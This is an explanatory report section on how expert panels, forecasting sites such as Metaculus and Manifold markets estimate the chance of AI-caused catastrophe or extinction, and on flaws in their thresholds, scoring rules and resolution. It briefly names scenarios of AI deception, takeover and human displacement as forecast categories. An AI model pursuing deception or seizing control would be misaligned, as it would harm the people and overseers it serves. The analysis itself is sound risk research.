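In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel directly about risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) again defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate forecasts for a world with slow AI progress up to 2030 and one with rapid progress. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe that AI directly causes.

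| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before any event could kill a tenth of humanity.

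As with the HLMI condition, calculating a single overall figure also requires the probability of each scenario. The first wave's answers can't be used for this because they are forecasts of vote shares. If the risk in a moderate world lies between the risks in the other two, the typical overall figure for 2100 should be between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely rapid progress is. Because that range is wide, the misreported question has some practical importance.

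The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In a world of rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. In a world of slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, so the 2% risk from AI implies a total of nearly 7%. The risk from other causes is therefore around 5% in both worlds, as if powerful AI had no effect on the danger from pandemics and nuclear war. Some panellists rejected this separation in their written explanations, arguing that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe.

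The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would meet a much lower threshold, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was higher, at 70%, although in the 2022 tournament they had thought extinction from AI much less likely than the experts did. The public's median was 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

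For those who assumed that such an event would happen by 2050, the median date was 2035. Combining the two medians implies roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035. An expert can therefore consider a deadly AI accident likely and a global catastrophe unlikely, and a headline about "AI disaster" could use either number.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of 272 experts, uses "catastrophic" for far smaller losses. It used the Delphi method, so over three rounds in late 2025 the experts could see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. For each of 24 AI risks, they spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage on the scale of a global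 collapse of democracy. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. Forecasting tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but their threshold of about 800 million deaths is 800 times as high, and a $100 billion loss is enough for LEAP's *smaller* event. Saeri and colleagues concede that their levels may not match across kinds of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also warn that the 18 figures don't make at least one catastrophe nearly certain, because the risks are likely to be correlated.

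### What thresholds settle and what they miss

A measurable threshold specifies how bad an outcome must be to count, which the five-option question can't do. Two people who give different probabilities that a tenth of humanity will die may still imagine different causes, but they have the same death toll in mind. Near-term thresholds also let the institute find out who forecasts well. For example, the panel's median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The institute will be able to compare these forecasts with the FBI's figures.

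A precise rule can exclude an event that most people would think belongs. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't resolve the question, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

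The threshold of 10% of people dying within five years also excludes slow population losses. A population that halved over two generations because people had fewer children would not meet it, since nobody need die early. The adversarial collaboration's wider list could include such a decline if misaligned AI caused it. The list's well-being threshold also covers futures in which everyone survives but life is miserable.

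A comfortable life under permanent AI rule would cross none of these thresholds. The population could grow and people could rate their lives at 8 out of 10 while having no say in what happens to them. In the earlier example, five researchers who expected this future put it in five different categories. Under thresholds based on death and misery, all five would count as expecting no catastrophe, including the one who considers this future extremely bad. One reader of the adversarial collaboration thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and so found the institute's emphasis on extinction confusing.

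LEAP comes closest to measuring lost power with its question about authoritarian government, which is based on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two more will join them by 2040. The question covers a few people taking power from the rest, which a death count would not measure. It wouldn't cover AI systems taking power from everyone, because the index rates how countries are governed, and a country could still hold elections after its government had stopped making the important decisions.

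The collaboration's question about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future addresses this, but it sets no measurable threshold. Participants gave the year in which they expected to agree that displacement had happened. The reader who objected to the focus on extinction asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers who truly served their interests, or gradually turning themselves into artificial intelligences. The institute noted that some participants might not consider displacement bad, and that its definition of an AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

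## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Metaculus and Manifold are popular websites where anyone can write and answer questions about the future. Metaculus users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction". Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Traders buy shares in an answer, and each share pays 1 mana if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 0.30 mana, anyone who thinks the answer is more than 30% likely expects to gain by buying it, so people read the price as a probability.

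Users choose which questions to answer, so the crowd differs from one question to the next.

### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Users of Metaculus and Manifold then turned the five into forecasting questions. The table lists the worlds roughly from best to worst, with two sets of values from Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) and one each from Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* (market A) and *Which AI future will we get?* (market B).

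| World | What happens | Metaculus, 195 forecasters | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Market A, 77 traders | Market B, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularia | AIs that improve themselves act as "benevolent gods" | 12.8% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Futurama | AI changes life as much as the Industrial Revolution did but remains a tool | 30.8% | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls and AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did | 29.5% | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
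| AI-Dystopia | AI is as powerful as in Futurama, but brings surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality | 19.2% | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Paperclipalypse | Superintelligent AIs that oppose or ignore humanity cause its extinction | 7.7% | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

The Metaculus question opened in January 2024 and should resolve on 1 January 2050. As the number of forecasters grew from 195 to 230, the probability of AI-Fizzle fell by more than half and that of Paperclipalypse doubled. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so new and updated forecasts can shift the result quickly. With 245 forecasters, Futurama stood at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, leaving 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together.

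The Metaculus percentages add to 100%, which medians usually don't. The published numbers are consistent with the site taking the median for each world and scaling the five medians up to total 100%. With 230 forecasters, medians such as 20% and 27.1% would be a surprising coincidence, but medians of 17%, 23%, 10%, 21% and 14% add to 85%, and dividing each by 0.85 gives exactly the figures in the table. The middle forecaster therefore probably gave Paperclipalypse 14%, not the published 16.5%.

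The list mixes two questions, how powerful AI becomes and whether the result is good. Only Singularia and Paperclipalypse involve AI that no longer needs people, so they come closest to what HLMI might lead to. If one of those two happens, the forecasts of the 230 Metaculus forecasters imply a 45% chance that it is Paperclipalypse, compared with 16% in market A and 61% in market B. In the thread *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a critic objected that the list sorts futures by outcome and then represents each group by an example far from the others. A future with generous AI tools and heavy surveillance would fall between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, so a forecaster has to guess which one it would count as.

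### Five years after AGI

In July 2024, Metaculus launched *Five Years After AGI*, a series of questions about what the world will look like five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The series has 33 questions, and forecasters should assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction unless told otherwise. The table gives some of the forecasts from mid-2026. The last column gives the range that contains the middle half of the forecast probability.

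| Five years after AGI | Forecasters | Community prediction | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 168 | 1% | – |
| Biological human population | 41 | 8.79 billion | 8.4–9.28 billion |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 28 | 39.7% | 17.7–55.6% |
| World economic growth per year | 35 | 7.41% | 3.38–11.6% |
| People in extreme poverty | 35 | 6.47% | 3.19–8.26% |
| US inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 29 | 48.7 | 39.8–58.7 |
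| Someone has uploaded a human mind to a computer | 85 | 4.5% | – |

Many people would struggle to place the world in these forecasts among AI Impacts' five options. The economy would grow more than twice as fast as it does now, while the share of Americans with jobs would fall from about 60% to 40%. Whether that is "extremely good" or "on balance bad" depends largely on who gets the money, and the inequality forecast covers too wide a range to determine that.

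The series' January 2036 end date is a problem. Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, and five years after that would be only weeks before the series ends. If the series uses that definition of AGI, there is nearly an even chance that the answers will come after the closing date, so Metaculus may have to extend the series.

### The causes of a catastrophe

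An older Metaculus series, Ragnarök, covers what might kill a large part of humanity. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, its creator defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, which is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Near extinction also requires a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. The results below, from September 2023, give more weight to forecasters with better records.

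| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | – |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The creator puts the combined chance of near extinction at about 1.9%, assuming that the causes are independent. That total is too low for this table, where AI alone accounts for 3.39%, and is probably left over from the post's first version in 2022. Combining the rows gives about 3.7% for near extinction and 12% for catastrophe, compared with the post's 17% for catastrophe. AI accounts for about half of the catastrophe risk and more than nine tenths of the near-extinction risk.

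A forecast of near extinction from AI multiplies three probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that AI causes it, and that an AI catastrophe kills nearly everyone. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), 410 forecasters gave a 28% chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred. For the third probability, Metaculus had a community prediction of 45% from 241 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts running from 13% to 86%. With 299 forecasters, the community prediction was 25%. If the first two probabilities stayed the same, that change would cut the chance of near extinction from AI by almost half.

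Different people answer each question, so the forecasts for the different steps may be inconsistent. More than one cause can also apply, because a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could each be a catastrophe.

### Scoring ordered categories

Platforms have to turn a forecast and an outcome into a score. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed adding up squared errors. If there are *K* categories, *pᵢ* is the probability given to category *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 for the category that happened and 0 for the others, then

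Brier score = (*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)².

A lower score is better. The formula treats the categories as unrelated labels, so an error about a neighbouring category costs as much as an error about a distant one. The ranked probability score uses running totals instead. Let *Pⱼ* be the sum of the first *j* probabilities and *Oⱼ* the sum of the first *j* outcomes. Then

ranked probability score = (*P*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*P*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*P*ₖ₋₁ − *O*ₖ₋₁)².

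The last category drops out because both running totals equal 1 by then. Suppose two people forecast AI's long-run impact using the five options, and the result is "on balance good".

| | Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| On balance good | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| On balance bad | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Extremely bad | 0 | 0% | 40% |
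| Brier score | | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ranked probability score | | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Ana and Ben both have a Brier score of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. For the ranked score, the outcome's running totals are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Ana's are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, so she is off by 0.4 once and scores 0.4² = 0.16. Ben's are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so he is off by 0.4 three times and scores 0.48. His score is three times as bad because his 40% was three steps from the right category and hers was one step away.

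Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it would also give Ana and Ben the same score on a multiple-choice question.

The ranked score also penalizes near misses less, which helps when a judge has to decide a close case. If Chloe puts 100% on "on balance good" and the judge chooses "extremely good", her Brier score is 2, the same as if the judge had chosen "extremely bad". Her ranked scores would be 1 and 3. But the ranked score requires everyone to agree on the order of the outcomes. Agreement is easy for the five options and harder for the five worlds, since some people would prefer AI-Fizzle to Futurama. The ranked score also treats the step from "on balance bad" to "extremely bad" as no bigger than any other.

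### Nobody collects after extinction

For an ordinary question, the Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance of human extinction by a certain date and reports a probability *f*. Counting only the error on "yes", her expected penalty is

0.2 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.8 × *f*²,

which is lowest when *f* is 20%. But if humanity is extinct, nobody computes her score, so the first term disappears. What remains, 0.8 × *f*², is lowest at 0%. Whatever she believes, reporting 0% gives the best score in every future in which there are scores, and the logarithmic rule has the same flaw.

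Traders face the same problem. No one could collect on a share in extinction, while a share against it pays 1 mana in every future where the trader survives to collect it. Traders who cared only about profit would push the price of extinction towards zero even if they all thought it likely.

A long wait for resolution weakens that pressure. If extinction by 2100 is trading at 20%, a share against it costs 0.80 mana and earns 0.20 after 74 years, a return of about 0.3% a year. Few people would tie up money for that, so the price could stay at 20% even if every trader thought extinction impossible. A member of Manifold's team, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, acknowledged that long-horizon markets can be inaccurate for this reason and mentioned loans to traders as one possible fix. The two markets on Aaronson and Barak's worlds show the effect. If Paperclipalypse traded at 7% on market A and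 30% on market B on the same day, a trader could buy it on A and bet against it on B, paying 0.77 mana for a certain 1 mana, provided that both markets resolve the same way. Market A resolves in 2150, so the return would be about 0.2% a year.

Some forecasters doubt that the missing reward matters much. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one person put the chance at roughly 1 in 10,000 that a Metaculus user will be alive in 2100, the site will still exist and the user will care about the points. The commenter concluded that anyone with the slightest interest in accuracy would ignore the incentive. Another commenter replied that the incentive is stronger for questions that resolve sooner. The clearest case is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which should resolve in 2036, when most of the forecasters will still be alive if humanity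 is. Its community prediction went from 2% with 142 forecasters to 1% with 168.

In Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, 44 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. The lower half averaged no more than 1%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. People who gave such high answers weren't trying to maximise their points, so the 1% median doesn't prove that forecasters in general were doing so. The gap between the median and the mean is also much wider than in AI Impacts' surveys, and the community prediction doesn't show it.

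Some Manifold markets can't reward correct forecasts. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* promotes one on how AI will kill everyone, if it does. "Gradual resource monopolization" was in the lead, followed by an engineered pandemic. The traders are in effect voting, since none of them would be alive to collect if an answer proved correct.

Another Manifold user tried to avoid the problem by postponing the judgement. The user plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100 what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market can then pay out even though the disaster didn't happen. But the judges will almost all live in a world that survived, and people who have survived a danger tend to think it was never very large.

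### Who decides what happened

Somebody has to declare a market's result, and when the outcomes are vague, traders are partly forecasting that person's opinion. The creator of market A plans to use the opinions of Manifold's moderators in 2150. One trader asked what happens if there are several godlike AIs and only some are benevolent. Another wondered whether it would count as AI-Fizzle if a world war stopped people from building superintelligence. Aaronson and Barak also think humanity could move from one world to another, so a judge in 2050 and one in 2150 could give different answers and both be right.

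The creator of market B admits that it is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when resolving it. The result is partly circular, because traders bet on what the creator will decide and the creator looks at their bets, so an answer can win because it is popular. The creator reserves the right to overrule prices that seem mistaken or manipulated, so one person makes the final decision.

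The vaguest question, which opened on Metaculus in 2020, is whether the arrival of AI far more intelligent than people will turn out well. It should resolve in 2300. It has 451 forecasters and a community prediction of 50%, which could mean that they consider good and bad futures equally likely, or that they have no idea and chose the middle.

*Long list of AI questions* suggests that a "resolution council" could settle questions that need subjective judgement, much as the Forecasting Research Institute uses its panel's opinion. A council makes a single eccentric decision less likely, but forecasters still have to predict what the council will think.

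### Fifteen ways for things to go well

Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, created a Manifold market on what will have gone right if it doesn't. The market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, has 593 traders and runs until 2200. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best possible transition to superintelligence and people alive today don't die or suffer another awful fate. The prices are probabilities conditional on an okay outcome, so they add up to about 100% however unlikely an okay outcome is.

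| Reason for an okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human data and feedback simply produces a kind AI | 17% | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough for people to solve each problem in time | 8% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that isn't on the list | 8% | 16% |
| Ordinary alignment work is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | 9% |
| AI systems do the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
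| Someone finds a new kind of AI that is easier to align | 9% | 6% |
| Humanity delays AI and makes a huge effort on alignment | 5% | 6% |
| A worldwide ban lasts until humans can enhance themselves | 7% | 3% |

The market's 20% threshold is so high that a rich and peaceful Earth under permanent AI rule would not count as okay. One reader in the thread *Manifold if okay AGI why* asked why 20% of the possible value should be okay and 0.00002% not, when even the smaller share could be far better than anything people can imagine. The reader had in mind AIs that leave humanity a tiny part of the galaxy.

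The reasons also overlap. AI systems could do the alignment research during a period of gradual progress, which would make two options true. Another option, at 5%, is that early AI improves human cooperation enough to solve alignment or slow AI down. Yudkowsky notes on the page that this option may not exclude the others. Whoever resolves the market will have to choose one reason, even if several apply.

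Yudkowsky also warns readers that listing fifteen separate stories may make an okay outcome feel more likely than it would as a single item, an effect called unpacking. The effect can also occur within the list, as it can in a survey. If someone split one reason into three versions, traders would probably give the three a higher total probability than the original.

Unlikely options can also stay overpriced when a market's deadline is distant. Betting against an option at 2% earns about 2% in total over 174 years, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Ten such options would add up to 20%. Yudkowsky included a joke option, that reality will be impressed by a long list of reasons and give it more probability. This couldn't be the reason for anything, but it stood at 3% when the market had 559 traders. It stood at 1% on a duplicate market that lets people bet against options.

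The problem is worse when users can add their own answers. On Manifold's version with user-submitted options, 349 traders put 15% on creating a "truth economy", 14% on "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" and 12% on an insult to Yudkowsky's reasoning. The first two promote the ideas of one user, Krantz, who wrote on the original market that these bets were mainly meant to convey information to influential people. Together they account for 29%, more than any serious reason. Near-duplicates, such as humanity coordinating to prevent unsafe AI (6%) and a permanent global moratorium on AGI (1.9%), split the rest.

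New options can also change what existing shares cover. Yudkowsky's "something wonderful" option covers everything not listed, so it narrows each time someone adds a reason. A trader could correctly predict that an unexpected breakthrough will save humanity and still lose because another user has since added that breakthrough as an option.

### A market that a survey can settle

One Manifold market avoids most of these difficulties by having traders predict researchers' survey answers instead of AI's actual impact. In *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), traders bet on whether the median for that category will exceed 5% in AI Impacts' next survey. The creator copied the survey's five-option question into the rules, and the published median will determine the result. The market will resolve within a few years instead of a century, while people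 are still alive to collect their winnings.

Much of the betting was about how the market's rules would be applied. The description named 2022 as the latest wave, although AI Impacts had already run another in October 2023, with a median of exactly 5%. If that wave counted as the next survey, the answer would be no, and one account that Manifold marks as a bot bet repeatedly on that reading. In March 2026 the creator ruled that the 2024 wave would decide the market and extended the deadline. The price was 64% when the market had 29 traders and 69% when it later had 49. A trader also asked the creator to confirm that the result would come from the five-option question, because the version of the direct question about losing control already had a median of 10%.

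The 2024 results are now out, but the 10% median that Portfolio reports is for the direct question, so it can't settle the market.

The 69% looks too high given the answers to the direct question. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% to that question rose by about 4.5 points between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, so a similar rise would bring that share to about 43% and leave the median at 5%, unless many people typed numbers such as 6% or 8%. The same rise from the 48% of 2022 would take the median above 5%. But the 2024 survey, like the 2023 one, also had respondents rate everyday risks, which may have held down the answers for "extremely bad" again.

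Manifold lists a companion market on whether "extremely good" will exceed 24%, and traders give this a 59% chance. In 2022 that category had a mean of 24% and a median of 10%, so the result could depend on which average the creator uses.
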